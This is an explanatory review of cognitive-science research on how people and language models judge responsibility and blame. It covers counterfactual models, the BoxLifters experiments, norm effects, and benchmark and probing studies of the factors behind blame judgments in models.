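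The third experiment compared the replacement model with counterfactual potency, a theory that an alternative matters more when it is easy to imagine. A busy carpenter could easily have said no, so the theory predicts that people will hold the carpenter more responsible for helping. Its predictions correlated with ratings at only .63 for craftspeople and .12 for gears. People gave more responsibility to gears that had been likely to work, and the tendency for craftspeople was in the same direction but uncertain. The replacement model makes no prediction about the contributor's own availability, though. Wu and Gerstenberg added a separate term for it, so the correlations of .92 and .98 reflect more than replaceability.

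They expect the model to apply to failures too, although they did not test any. A neighbor who forgets to water Alice's plants should seem less responsible if her other neighbors would also have forgotten. B's responsibility can therefore depend on which alternative is considered. If B had checked, the money would have been saved, but someone else in B's job might also have skipped the check. Lawyers ask similar questions when they apply the "but for" test to a defendant's actions, and when they ask what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's place.

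### What a vote reveals

Observers can also learn something about a person from an unexpected action. In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues propose that people judge responsibility by combining this information with how much difference the action made. They tested the idea with committees voting on policies. Suppose a Democrat votes against a policy her party supports. Their model predicts her vote from her party and the other members' votes, then measures how far her actual vote departs from that prediction. The more surprising the vote, the more an observer should attribute it to her own preferences and hold her responsible for the result.

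The model's second part measures how important the vote was, using Chockler and Halpern's formula and the number of votes that contributed to the outcome. The number matters because people don't consider all pivotal votes equally important. In the first experiment, with 40 participants, one policy needed all five votes and got them, while another needed one vote and got one. Every vote in favor was pivotal in both cases, but people rated the lone vote about 22 points more important than one of the five.

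A second experiment collected responsibility ratings from 208 people for 170 voting situations. The full model's predictions correlated with average ratings at .77, compared with .76 for importance alone and .37 for surprise alone. Surprise improved predictions on a stricter statistical test, but in these situations people mostly considered the difference the vote had made.

Pivotality mattered less when the policy was morally objectionable. In a third experiment, with 236 participants after exclusions, some people judged votes to change the font of government documents and others judged votes to bring back corporal punishment in schools. The estimated difference between a vote with no pivotality and a fully pivotal one was 38 points for the font and 9 points for corporal punishment, where the margin of error included zero. When another group rated how morally wrong the vote was, pivotality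 had no effect.

Langenhoff and colleagues think people pay more attention to character when they judge a moral matter. They did not measure what participants inferred about character in this experiment, and responsibility ratings for corporal punishment were already higher, which left less room for pivotality to raise them. Even so, if pivotality has little effect on a language model's judgments of a morally bad action, the model may still be responding much as people do.

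### Sequences of decisions

The voters and players above act independently, so an analyst can change one contribution without changing the others. When agents take turns, changing an early decision also changes what the others see and do later. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, study a simple case in which a woman called Jane and an AI share a car and must reach her workplace in time. Jane knows which roads are closed, the AI knows where traffic is congested, and neither knows about accidents. At some point the AI asks Jane who should drive, and her choice holds for the rest of the trip.

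The model simulates the trip one move at a time:

1. Jane and the AI see the squares around the car and rule out any map that doesn't fit.
2. When the AI is driving, Jane also learns from its choices. If it avoids the shortest road, she may infer that the road is congested.
3. The driver estimates the travel time in each direction and usually takes the fastest.
4. When the AI asks who should drive, Jane simulates the rest of the trip with each driver and usually picks the one more likely to arrive on time.

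To predict how responsible people will hold Jane for a late arrival, the model reverses her choice of driver and simulates the trip. It combines the chance of arriving on time in that simulation with how likely Jane was to make her original choice. For the AI, the model simulates the trip without the AI's help, and assigns the AI more responsibility when Jane has less.

Fifty people judged 16 failed trips, grouped into eight pairs. In each pair, the car took the same route and Jane made the same choice, but the opposite choice would have succeeded in only one of the trips. People held Jane about 6.5 points more responsible when the opposite choice would have succeeded, with an uncertainty interval from −0.8 to 13.8. This is much weaker evidence of counterfactual thinking than the pairs of identical ball collisions provide.

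The model's predictions nevertheless correlated with average ratings of Jane at .83, while her actual contribution, measured by how long she drove, correlated with them at only .38. For the AI, driving time correlated more strongly with ratings (.96) than the model's predictions did (.64), although ratings of the AI varied little from trip to trip. People may have treated Jane and the AI differently mainly because Jane alone decided who would drive and the AI was there to assist her, rather than because the AI is a machine. An experiment with the roles reversed could separate these explanations.

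Participants also differed widely. When the researchers compared six models of each person's ratings of Jane, the model based on the time she drove fit best for 21 of the 50 people, and the full model fit best for only 3. The average ratings therefore don't show that many participants judged Jane mainly by what she did.

The experiment also made it easy to choose which decision to change, because Jane made only one choice about who would drive. In a longer run with dozens of decisions, an observer would have to pick one and then work out how every later decision would have changed.

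## The box-lifting experiments

The alternatives are easier to work out in the box-lifting task than in the car trip, because two people make one decision each and the description contains every number needed to calculate what would have happened if either had decided differently. Xiang and colleagues took the task from earlier studies of people, gave it to language models, and compared the people's and the models' answers with the same seven formulas. This is the most direct test so far of whether language models use counterfactuals when they assign responsibility.

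### The task

In a fictional game show called BoxLifters, two contestants try to lift a box together. A contestant's strength, from 1 to 10, is the greatest force they can exert, and effort is the fraction of that strength they use. The contestants succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box. In one failure from the experiments, the box weighs 5 and both contestants have a strength of 5. One makes an effort of 20% and exerts a force of 1, and the other makes an effort of 60% and exerts a force of 3, so their combined force of 4 is too small to lift the box.

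In *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks*, Xiang, Landy and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments with 717 people in total. They found that the responsibility people assigned to someone depended both on how hard that person had tried and on whether trying more or less hard could have changed the outcome. The same account also fitted separate data from 99 people.

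The language models received 55 scenarios based on one of these experiments. In every scenario the contestants were equal in either strength, effort or force, which helps to separate the three. If two contestants are equally strong, the one who tries harder exerts more force. If they try equally hard, the stronger one exerts more force. If they exert the same force, the weaker one tried harder.

People saw pictures of the contestants, while the language models read a text that gave the same numbers and the result. After a failure, the question was how much each contestant was "to be blamed for the team's loss". After a success, it was how much each was to be credited for the victory. Blame here means only responsibility for a failure. The models answered with a number from 0 to 10. Each prompt asked about one contestant, and the researchers also swapped the order of the contestants, so each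 model answered 220 prompts.

### Seven models of responsibility

Each of the seven formulas is a cognitive model, a proposal about which facts a judge uses and how the judge combines them. Three use only what a contestant actually contributed. The Force model is based on production accounts of causation and on studies in which children gave larger rewards to partners who had produced more. The Strength model is based on a finding that people blame stronger players more for failures. The Effort model is based on findings that people give more credit for a good deed that took effort, and punish lack of effort more than lack of ability.

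Another three use counterfactuals. They need P, the probability that a contestant would have changed the outcome by making a different effort while the partner's effort stayed the same. After a failure, the models consider every higher level of effort, in steps of 0.01 up to 1. After a success, they consider every lower level down to 0. All levels count as equally likely, so P is a simple share:

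After a failure: P = share of levels E′ above E at which E′ × S + F₂ ≥ W

After a success: P = share of levels E′ below E at which E′ × S + F₂ < W

Here E is the contestant's actual effort, S is the contestant's strength, F₂ is the partner's force and W is the weight of the box. In the next table, F is the contestant's own force, Fmax is the greatest force possible in the game, which is 10, and P₂ is the partner's probability of changing the outcome.

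| Model | Blame after a failure | Credit after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Fmax − F | F |
| Strength | S | S |
| Effort | 1 − E | E |
| Focal-agent counterfactual | P | P |
| Non-focal-agent counterfactual | 1 − P₂ | 1 − P₂ |
| Both-agent counterfactual | Average of the two models above | Average of the two models above |
| Ensemble | Average of Effort and Both-agent | Average of Effort and Both-agent |

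In the non-focal-agent model, the contestant being judged (the focal agent) is less responsible if the partner could easily have changed the outcome. The formulas predict ratings only up to a constant factor, and the researchers did not fit them to anyone's answers.

In a made-up example of a failed lift, the box weighs 8. Contestant A has a strength of 4 and an effort of 75%, and contestant B has a strength of 10 and an effort of 30%. Each exerts a force of 3, so together they fall short by 2. Even at full effort, A would exert only 4, for a total of 7, so A's P is 0. B needed to exert a force of 5, which takes an effort of 50%. Of the 70 effort levels above 30%, 51 would have been enough, so B's P is 51/70, or about 0.73.

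The Ensemble model averages the two counterfactual terms, then averages the result with the Effort model's blame score. For A, the counterfactual terms are 0 and 1 − 0.73, which average about 0.14. The Effort model's score for A is 0.25, so the Ensemble score is about 0.19. For B, the counterfactual terms are 0.73 and 1 and the Effort score is 0.70, so the Ensemble score is about 0.78.

The table shows all seven predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows a success by the same pair, with the same efforts and a box that weighs only 5.

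| Model | Failure: blame for A | Failure: blame for B | Success: credit for A | Success: credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Strength | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Effort | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Focal-agent counterfactual | 0 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Non-focal-agent counterfactual | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both-agent counterfactual | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
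| Ensemble | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

### People and three GPT models

The Ensemble model described people's answers best, with a correlation of .92 for failures and .90 for successes. Xiang and colleagues compared people's answers with those of the OpenAI models GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.

When two contestants were equally strong, GPT-4o and GPT-4, like people, gave more credit to the one who had tried harder and more blame to the other. GPT-4o-mini also gave more credit to the one who had tried harder, but blamed both equally. These scenarios don't separate effort from force, since the contestant who tried harder also exerted more force.

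The other two kinds of scenario do separate them. When the contestants had tried equally hard, people gave them similar credit and blame, but all three language models gave more credit to the stronger contestant, who had exerted more force, and more blame to the weaker one. When the contestants had exerted equal force, as in the constructed case, the language models treated them about the same, but people gave more credit to the weaker contestant, who had tried harder, and more blame to the stronger one, who had held back.

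The correlations agree with this pattern for failures and are much less clear for successes.

| Correlation of the model's answers with | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force model, failures | .35 | .70 | .71 |
| Ensemble model, failures | −.13 | .21 | .34 |
| People's answers, failures | −.11 | .20 | .46 |
| Force model, successes | .80 | .58 | .82 |
| Ensemble model, successes | .76 | .61 | .79 |
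| People's answers, successes | .89 | .79 | .90 |

When assigning blame for failures, GPT-4o and GPT-4 followed force much more closely than they followed people's judgments. When assigning credit for successes, all three language models agreed with people more closely than with the Force model or any of the other six formulas. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the agreement between people and language models hides different mechanisms. The results support this conclusion well for blame, but for credit, the language models and people seem to share something that none of the seven formulas describes.

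### Bonuses

In a second experiment, the language models read the same scenarios and decided how large a bonus each contestant should get, again from 0 to 10. The contestants hadn't known about the bonus, so they could not have worked harder to earn it.

People decide on bonuses differently from how they judge responsibility. *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort* (Xiang, Landy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 360 people in which bonuses depended only on how much effort contestants had actually made. In two further experiments, with 358 people, some contestants had been told how hard to try. Participants still rewarded effort, but the exact amount of effort affected bonuses more when contestants had chosen it themselves. The researchers suggest that people judge responsibility by looking back at what caused an outcome, whereas they may give a bonus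 to encourage someone to keep trying.

The Effort model predicted people's bonuses almost perfectly, with correlations of .98 after failures and .97 after successes. The Force model was again the best description of the language models:

| Correlation of the model's bonuses with | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force model, failures | .73 | .76 | .81 |
| People's bonuses, failures | .38 | .70 | .65 |
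| Force model, successes | .71 | .72 | .95 |
| People's bonuses, successes | .55 | .71 | .81 |

Like people, the language models gave smaller bonuses after failures. But when two contestants had exerted equal force, the models rewarded them about equally, while people gave more to the weaker one, who had tried harder.

This result shows that the models' preference for force over effort is partly separate from whether they use counterfactuals. People did not use counterfactuals to set bonuses, so a failure to imagine alternatives can't explain why the models disagreed with them here. They disagreed because they valued different parts of what the contestants had actually done. After failures, GPT-4o agreed with people much more about bonuses (.70) than about blame (.20), perhaps because people's blame also depends on what the contestants could have done.

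### Ten models from three companies

A follow-up by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, *Actual or counterfactual?*, added the older GPT-3.5, four Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba. The number before the B in a Llama or Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. The table shows how well four of the cognitive models matched each language model's blame ratings, and then how well two matched its credit ratings.

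| Language model | Blame: Force | Blame: Effort | Blame: Both-agent | Blame: Ensemble | Credit: Force | Credit: Both-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −.38 | −.45 | −.11 | −.33 | .90 | .78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .35 | .09 | −.33 | −.13 | .80 | .79 |
| GPT-4o | .70 | .39 | −.04 | .21 | .58 | .72 |
| GPT-4 | .71 | .49 | .10 | .34 | .82 | .80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .32 | −.09 | −.42 | −.29 | .80 | .79 |
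| Llama-3.1-70B | .73 | .40 | .03 | .25 | .77 | .80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | .49 | .38 | .15 | .30 | .66 | .69 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | .62 | .44 | .21 | .38 | .79 | .81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −.78 | −.70 | −.16 | −.49 | .85 | .79 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .41 | .45 | .30 | .43 | .85 | .77 |

Force was the best predictor of blame for seven of the ten models: all four Llamas and every GPT except GPT-3.5. Effort, force and the Ensemble predicted Qwen2.5-72B's blame judgments about equally well, but none predicted them closely.

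GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B tended to blame contestants more when they had exerted more force. The correlation of −.78 for Qwen2.5-7B is too strong to be noise. The model may have given a higher number to whoever did more, whether the question was about credit or blame. That would explain why the table shows sensible credit ratings but reversed blame ratings.

Larger models generally agreed more with people about failures. In a broader comparison of 32 language models, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) also finds that agreement with people about responsibility and blame rises with model size. In the box task, larger models' blame ratings moved closer to both the Force model and the Ensemble model, so their greater agreement with people did not mean that they had stopped relying on force. The one partial exception is the step from the 70-billion to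 the 405-billion version of Llama 3.1, where the match with force fell from .73 to .62 and the match with the both-agent counterfactual model rose from .03 to .21. This is a single comparison and the counterfactual match is still weak, but even larger models might behave differently.

### Why successes and failures differ

Xiang and colleagues suggest that language models may be better at imagining how a success could have failed than how a failure could have succeeded. They cite separate evidence that language models learn more efficiently from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones.

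The formulas offer a simpler explanation. After a success, the counterfactual models lower a contestant's effort from its actual level to zero, which lowers the contestant's force from its actual level to zero. Strength makes no difference to this. If the partner could not have lifted the box alone, then apart from rounding

P = (W − F₂) / F

and if the partner could have done so, P is 0. In the successful lift above, the box weighs 5 and both forces are 3, so P is 2/3 for both contestants, even though B is far stronger. It follows from the formula that the both-agent model never gives less credit to the contestant who exerted more force, and always gives equal credit when the forces are equal. Someone who only compared forces would therefore seem to be considering what would have happened otherwise.

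After a failure, the counterfactual models raise effort from its actual level to its maximum, so force rises to the limit of the contestant's strength. If full effort would have been enough,

P = (S − (W − F₂)) / (S − F)

and otherwise P is 0. Strength now matters a great deal, because unused strength is what could have saved the lift. The Force model ignores it. In the constructed failure, the two models therefore disagree about A and B even though the forces are equal.

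High correlations for successes are therefore poor evidence for or against the use of counterfactuals. For six of the ten language models, the Force and both-agent models predicted credit almost equally well, with correlations within .03 of each other. For GPT-4o, the both-agent model predicted credit clearly better, with a correlation of .72 compared with .58 for Force. Xiang and colleagues name Force as the best description of GPT-4o because they consider successes and failures together, and Force predicts GPT-4o's judgments better only for failures.

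Successes help to separate force from effort. When two contestants exerted equal force, the both-agent model predicts equal credit, so only effort can explain why people gave more credit to the one who tried harder. The language models did not give that contestant more credit. The evidence that they relied more on force than on effort therefore comes from both successes and failures, but the evidence that they neglected counterfactuals comes only from failures.

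### What the blame ratings rule out

For failed lifts, the both-agent counterfactual model's predictions were almost unrelated to the blame ratings of GPT-4o (−.04) and GPT-4 (.10). If GPT-4o and GPT-4 had based blame on how easily each contestant could have saved the lift by trying harder, their ratings should have matched those predictions much more closely.

The ratings do not rule out every kind of simulation. A judge might imagine each contestant pulling with any force up to 10, ignoring that A can't exceed 4. In the constructed failure, either contestant would then save the lift with a force of 5 or more. The judge would give each a probability of about 0.71 of doing so and blame them equally. When the forces differ, such a judge would blame whoever pulled less, as the Force model predicts. The experiment shows that the language models took too little account of what each contestant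 was able to do, but not whether they imagined an impossible alternative or none at all.

The link between the Force model and production is also weaker for failures. In a successful lift, the contestants' forces raise the box, so they can be said to produce the success. In a failed lift, nobody's force produced the failure, because both contestants were pulling toward success. Blame in the Force model depends on how far each contestant fell short of a force of 10, which is a comparison with something that did not happen. In the constructed case, A's blame is 0.70, although A was already close to full effort and could never have come near 10.

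The same habit could lead a judge to assign blame wrongly in other settings. If a judge measured only how much each agent had done, it would blame the checker in the market report case equally whether or not the checker had access to the accounts. The box task is too artificial to show whether language models make this mistake when they read the records of AI agents.

Xiang and colleagues offer several explanations for the preference for force. Force determines whether the box goes up, so it is a natural basis for judging by results alone. People value effort partly because it shows that someone wants to contribute and is likely to improve, but a model trained on internet text may not learn to value it in the same way. The language models may also have been unable to work out what would have happened otherwise, or they may have been able to but left it out of their judgments. The experiments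 cannot distinguish these last two possibilities, because they only had the models assign blame, credit or a bonus, and never had them judge whether the team would have succeeded if a particular contestant had tried harder.

Nor did the researchers examine the internal activity of the language models, so it remains open how the models arrived at their answers.

### Answers without reasoning

The language models answered without first reasoning in writing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researchers took the average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If a model gave a probability of 40% to 5 and 60% to 10, they recorded its answer as 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8. This method gets a whole distribution of answers from one query and takes little compute, but it measures only the model's immediate response.

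The method may have put the counterfactual models at a disadvantage. To work out that B could have made the lift succeed, a language model would have to subtract A's force of 3 from 8, compare the remaining 5 with B's strength of 10, and consider how much more effort B could have made, before it produced a single number. The method is much less likely to explain the preference for force over effort, because the prompt stated both and a model could have based its answer on either without calculation.

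Research on other tasks suggests that reasoning could change the results, but it is hard to predict in which direction. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 language models 11 problems about two independent causes of one effect. The models estimated probabilities, such as how likely one cause was given that the effect and the other cause were present. They either answered with only a number or reasoned step by step first. Models whose estimates had agreed least with people's generally agreed more with them after reasoning, with rank correlations of up to about .85.

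Reasoning also moved many models further from people in one respect. If an effect has occurred and one cause is known to be present, the other cause becomes less likely, because the known cause already explains the effect. People make this adjustment only weakly, while most of the language models made it more strongly, and reasoning often strengthened it further. A model that reasons about the box task might therefore follow the Ensemble model as people do, or it might apply a stated rule, such as the one for force, more strictly than before.

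Reasoning can also shift responsibility ratings overall. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compares seven families of language models with reasoning mode on and off, using decisions about the care of patients. Reasoning raised ratings of the patients' responsibility in five of the seven families. The largest shifts, in Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash, averaged more than 0.7 points. An overall rise does not show whether the models gave more weight to what a patient could have done differently.

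The box-lifting experiments tested models from 2023 and 2024, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a replication with a current reasoning model. The results are good evidence of how those older models answered without reasoning, but weak evidence about the models people now use to assign blame.

Repeating the experiments would be most informative for failed lifts in which the contestants used equal force but had unequal strength, because the Force and Ensemble models differ sharply there. Researchers could also ask each language model, as a separate question, whether full effort by A or by B would have lifted the box. If a model answered correctly but still blamed both contestants equally, it would be able to work out the alternative outcome but would not be using it to assign blame. Xiang and colleagues suggest two changes to the prompt that might alter such a model's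 ratings. One is to say that the contestants will work together again, which gives the model a reason to take effort into account. The other is to point out that what the contestants could have done is relevant.

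## Norms, intention, knowledge and control in people and in models

The contestants in the box-lifting task break no rules, want the same result and have the same job. So the task could show that older language models judged mainly by force, but it couldn't show how they treat someone who broke a rule, meant to do harm or didn't know about the danger. In the market report case, how much blame B deserves depends largely on facts like whether checking was B's job and whether B had access to the accounts.

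### Why people pick out the rule-breaker

In one story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors have to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. She would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one, yet people tend to say that the professor caused the problem. They are less likely to say this in a version where professors may take pens too.

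*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reviews this finding and several related ones. People pick out unusual events as causes, much as they pick out forbidden ones. For example, they say that a dropped match caused a forest fire and don't mention the oxygen, because oxygen is always there. When what is usual conflicts with what is allowed, the rule seems to matter more. In one version of the pen story, professors always took pens, against the rules, and assistants never did, though they were allowed to. People still mostly named the professor as the cause.

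Icard and colleagues explain these effects by how people imagine alternatives. People can't consider every way events might have gone, so they sample a few, and they more readily imagine what is common or proper. Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, cite some direct evidence that people who read a story and suggest how it could have gone differently tend to mention frequent or morally better alternatives.

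To judge an event, an observer sometimes tests whether it was necessary, as in the "but for" test, by imagining that it did not happen while everything else stayed the same. At other times the observer imagines that the event did happen but lets the other circumstances vary. The event then counts as a cause if the outcome still occurs. If the observer imagines the event happening with probability p, its causal strength is

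strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

Here p measures how readily the event comes to mind, which can differ from how often it happens. Suppose p is .1 for the professor, who shouldn't take a pen, and .9 for the assistant, who may. Both pens were needed, so necessity is 1 for each person, and sufficiency is the probability of imagining that the other person takes a pen. The professor's strength is .9 × 1 + .1 × .9 = .99, and the assistant's is .1 × 1 + .9 × .1 = .19.

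The table applies the formula to the pens and to a game that Alex wins with a coin flip and a roll of two dice. The last column covers the case where either event alone would be enough for the outcome. In that case, necessity is 0 because the other event also happened, and sufficiency is 1. The probabilities for the pens are invented, and those for the game follow from the coin and the dice.

| Event judged | Its p | p of the other event | Strength if both are needed | Strength if either is enough |
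|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor takes a pen, against the rules | .10 | .90 | .99 | .10 |
| Assistant takes a pen, as allowed | .90 | .10 | .19 | .90 |
| Either person takes a pen, both allowed | .90 | .90 | .91 | .90 |
| Coin lands heads, and the dice must total more than 2 | .50 | .97 | .99 | .50 |
| Coin lands heads, and the dice must total more than 11 | .50 | .03 | .51 | .50 |

The last two rows match the results of an experiment. When Alex needed both heads and a good roll to win, people were less inclined to say he won because of the coin if a good roll was very unlikely. When either was enough, the difficulty of the roll did not affect how they judged the coin.

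Icard and colleagues also derived a new prediction from the formula. If either event is enough on its own to produce the outcome, an abnormal event should seem less of a cause than a normal one, the reverse of what happens with the pens. They found this reversal in two experiments.

In the market report case, the loss required both A's slip and B's missed check. Suppose p is .1 for the slip. If nobody had asked B to check, p for the missed check might be .9, which gives A a strength of .99 and B a strength of .19. If checking was B's job, p for the missed check might be .1, which gives both a strength of .91. B's duty therefore raises B's strength from .19 to .91, even though the events are the same. This also helps to explain why people ignore the friends who could have called the client with better advice but didn't.

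The psychologist Mark Alicke's alternative explanation is that people exaggerate the professor's part in causing the problem because they want to blame the professor for breaking a rule. People who disagree about the morality of abortion or euthanasia also disagree about what those who perform them cause, which fits both explanations. The dice result supports Icard and colleagues' explanation, since nobody wants to blame a dice roll, although rule-breaking and unusual events might have different explanations. The reversed effect is harder to explain on Alicke's view, because the wish to blame should make a wrongful abnormal event seem more of a cause even when the other event would have been enough.

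A language model could name the rule-breaker as the cause for either reason, or for neither. People often write that someone "caused" a problem when they mean the person was at fault, and a model may have learned this use of the word. A norm effect in a model's answers would therefore be weak evidence that the model simulates alternatives.

### Models and the psychologists' own stories

*MoCa*, an early comparison by Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), used 144 stories about causes and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 papers in cognitive science. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up, and the horse breaks. The researchers collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story. They classed a story as ambiguous if people were almost evenly divided, and otherwise as a yes or a no.

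GPT-4, the best model at the time, agreed with people on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. The three classes of causal story were about equally common, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed on 35%. On the moral stories, a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have agreed on 47%, more than GPT-4 did. Nie and colleagues also estimated how much each factor, such as a broken norm, shifted the answers, and found that models weighted the factors quite differently from people. The models tested are now long out of date.

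Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, tried to make models answer more like people by giving them a theory. Their method, HCR-Reasoner (AC-Reason in an earlier version of the paper), has three stages:

1. The language model lists the events in the story, whether each one happened and in what order.
2. For each possible cause, the model decides whether it was necessary for the outcome, whether it was sufficient, and whether it meets Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause. It also decides whether the event broke a norm and whether an agent intended it.
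3. A fixed rule combines these answers. If several events were all needed, for example, an event counts as a cause if it broke a norm or was intentional.

One story shows how the rule applies to omissions. Janet's job is to oil the machines in a factory, and she forgets one. Kate, who works in human resources, notices and knows how to oil the machine but leaves it, and it breaks down. Oiling it was not Kate's responsibility, but most people say that her not oiling it caused the breakdown. Under the rule, it is also a cause, because Kate knowingly left the machine without oil.

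Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,093 stories, most of which GPT-4o had adapted from stories in published experiments. The table shows how often several models' answers matched the recorded human consensus.

| Model | Plain answer | Step-by-step reasoning | First two stages only | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 62.5% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 59.4% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
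| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 65.4% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9% | 62.0% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5% | 64.7% | 65.9% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | not tested | 58.9% | 69.7% |

For most of these models, identifying the factors helped little unless the rule then combined them. This suggests the models could often identify whether someone broke a norm or made a difference, but didn't combine these facts as people do.

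However, the test favors the method. The researchers checked the adapted stories with the same rule, which gave the recorded answer every time it had the right facts. On the original stories, the gains were about 3 to 12 percentage points. Even there the rule has an advantage, because it summarizes findings from the kind of experiments the stories came from.

A model that follows this method answers counterfactual questions because its instructions require it to decide whether an event was necessary, which means working out what would have happened without it. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before answering, but without the method its answers matched people's less often than GPT-4's did.

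### The path model of blame

Norms affect which events people call causes. To decide how much blame someone deserves, people also need to know what that person intended, knew and could have done. The path model of Malle and colleagues, illustrated earlier with the market report case, describes when each of these facts matters.

The model has two paths. If the agent acted intentionally, blame depends on their reasons, and a good reason can remove most of it. If not, blame depends on whether they had a duty to prevent the event and were able to, which includes being able to foresee it.

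New information can move the observer to the other path. If B seems to have forgotten the check, the observer asks whether checking was B's job and whether B had the accounts. But if a message later shows that B saw the wrong figure and let it through to embarrass A, the observer has to consider B's reasons instead.

The path model therefore predicts that intention and duty each increase blame, and also that duty matters more when the harm was unintentional and reasons matter more when it was intentional. A judge that only added up points for each factor might often agree with people, but would not reproduce this dependence on intention.

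Counterfactual simulation is most useful for deciding whether an agent could have prevented the event. An observer can often learn B's job from the story, but has to work out what a check would have achieved unless the story includes that too.

### Five factors in 32 language models

Yu and colleagues tested language models on five factors from theories of blame:

- Intention: whether the agent deliberately performed the action, even if the agent did not want the harm.
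- Voluntariness: whether the agent acted freely and not under orders or pressure.
- Foreknowledge: whether the agent knew, or should have foreseen, that the harm could follow.
- Control: whether the agent had the practical means, skill or opportunity to prevent the harm.
- Obligation: whether the agent had a duty to prevent it.

Their benchmark has 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. Most come from constructed stories about events such as a traffic accident, a drowning or a military strike. In one, a general lets a platoon leader choose between two targets, not knowing that one is a building with workers inside. The platoon leader knows about the workers but orders a strike on the building anyway. The rest of the questions come from rewritten posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

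For each agent, a model had to rate responsibility or blame as high, medium, low or none. Two psychologists had rated the same cases independently, and Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which both gave the same rating. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with two experts on fairly clear cases rather than with people in general.

Grok-4.3 came closest to the experts, giving the same rating on 58.00% of questions. On the constructed stories, its ranking of the agents within a story had an average correlation of .627 with the experts' ranking. Always giving the most common rating would match the experts on about 41% of responsibility questions. The benchmark included many small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, so stronger models may agree with the experts more.

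Across all 32 models, average exact agreement with the experts' ratings was higher for responsibility (43.1%) than for blame (39.8%), but the models ranked agents better by blame. They often gave the more blameworthy agent a higher rating but chose a different level of blame from the experts.

Rankings were worse when one agent had authority over another. Grok-4.3's responsibility rankings had an average correlation of .665 with the experts' when the agents had no special relationship, but only .320 in chains of command and .231 in stories about supervisors who failed to prevent someone else's mistake. The supervisor stories have only two agents, so a single tie or reversal changes the correlation a lot. The experts also agreed with each other less about supervisors. Even so, the weakness matters for teams of AI agents, in which one agent often gives orders to others or checks their work.

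Telling the models to consider all five factors raised average agreement only slightly, from 40.5% to 41.9%. Asking them to reason step by step without naming the factors raised it to 43.1%. As with HCR-Reasoner, listing the relevant factors in the prompt seems to help little unless the model can also combine them.

### Factors inside the models

Yu and colleagues also looked for the five factors in the internal activity of five small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the hidden state whether a factor was present. For the constructed stories, they trained the probe on seven types of event and tested it on an eighth, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing plots.

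In the three larger models, the probes for intention and obligation were right almost 90% of the time at some layers, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for the other factors were less accurate. Hidden states already contained much of this information before the models wrote any reasoning.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Yu and colleagues tested whether changing the hidden states changed the ratings. For each factor, they took the direction that the probe associated with the factor's presence and removed what it shared with the other factors' directions. They then shifted the hidden state along the resulting direction just before the model gave its rating. If the model uses a factor, strengthening it should raise the rating and weakening it should lower the rating.

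A factor passed the test at a given layer if the rating moved as predicted on significantly more than half of the questions. The change also had to beat the changes produced by a shift of equal size in a random direction and by a shift along a direction learned from shuffled labels.

| Factor | Result of changing the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Intention | Passed in all five models for both responsibility and blame, 60% and 80% of the way through the layers |
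| Obligation | Same as for intention |
| Voluntariness | Passed in all five models at some middle layers |
| Foreknowledge | Passed for both judgments in the Llama models, but only for responsibility in the Qwen models |
| Control | Passed at only a few isolated layers |

These results go beyond agreement with people, because they show that shifting a model's hidden state can change its verdict in the direction that theories of blame predict. But the researchers may not have changed how the model represents factors such as intention. Just before a model answers, its hidden state also reflects the answer it is about to give. Agents who act deliberately usually receive higher ratings, so a probe for intention could partly detect that the next word will be "high". Shifting the hidden state in that direction would then raise the rating without changing how the model represents intention.

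Yu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by changing the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model started to reason. Some effects remained, especially in the Llama models, but they were much less consistent across models and factors.

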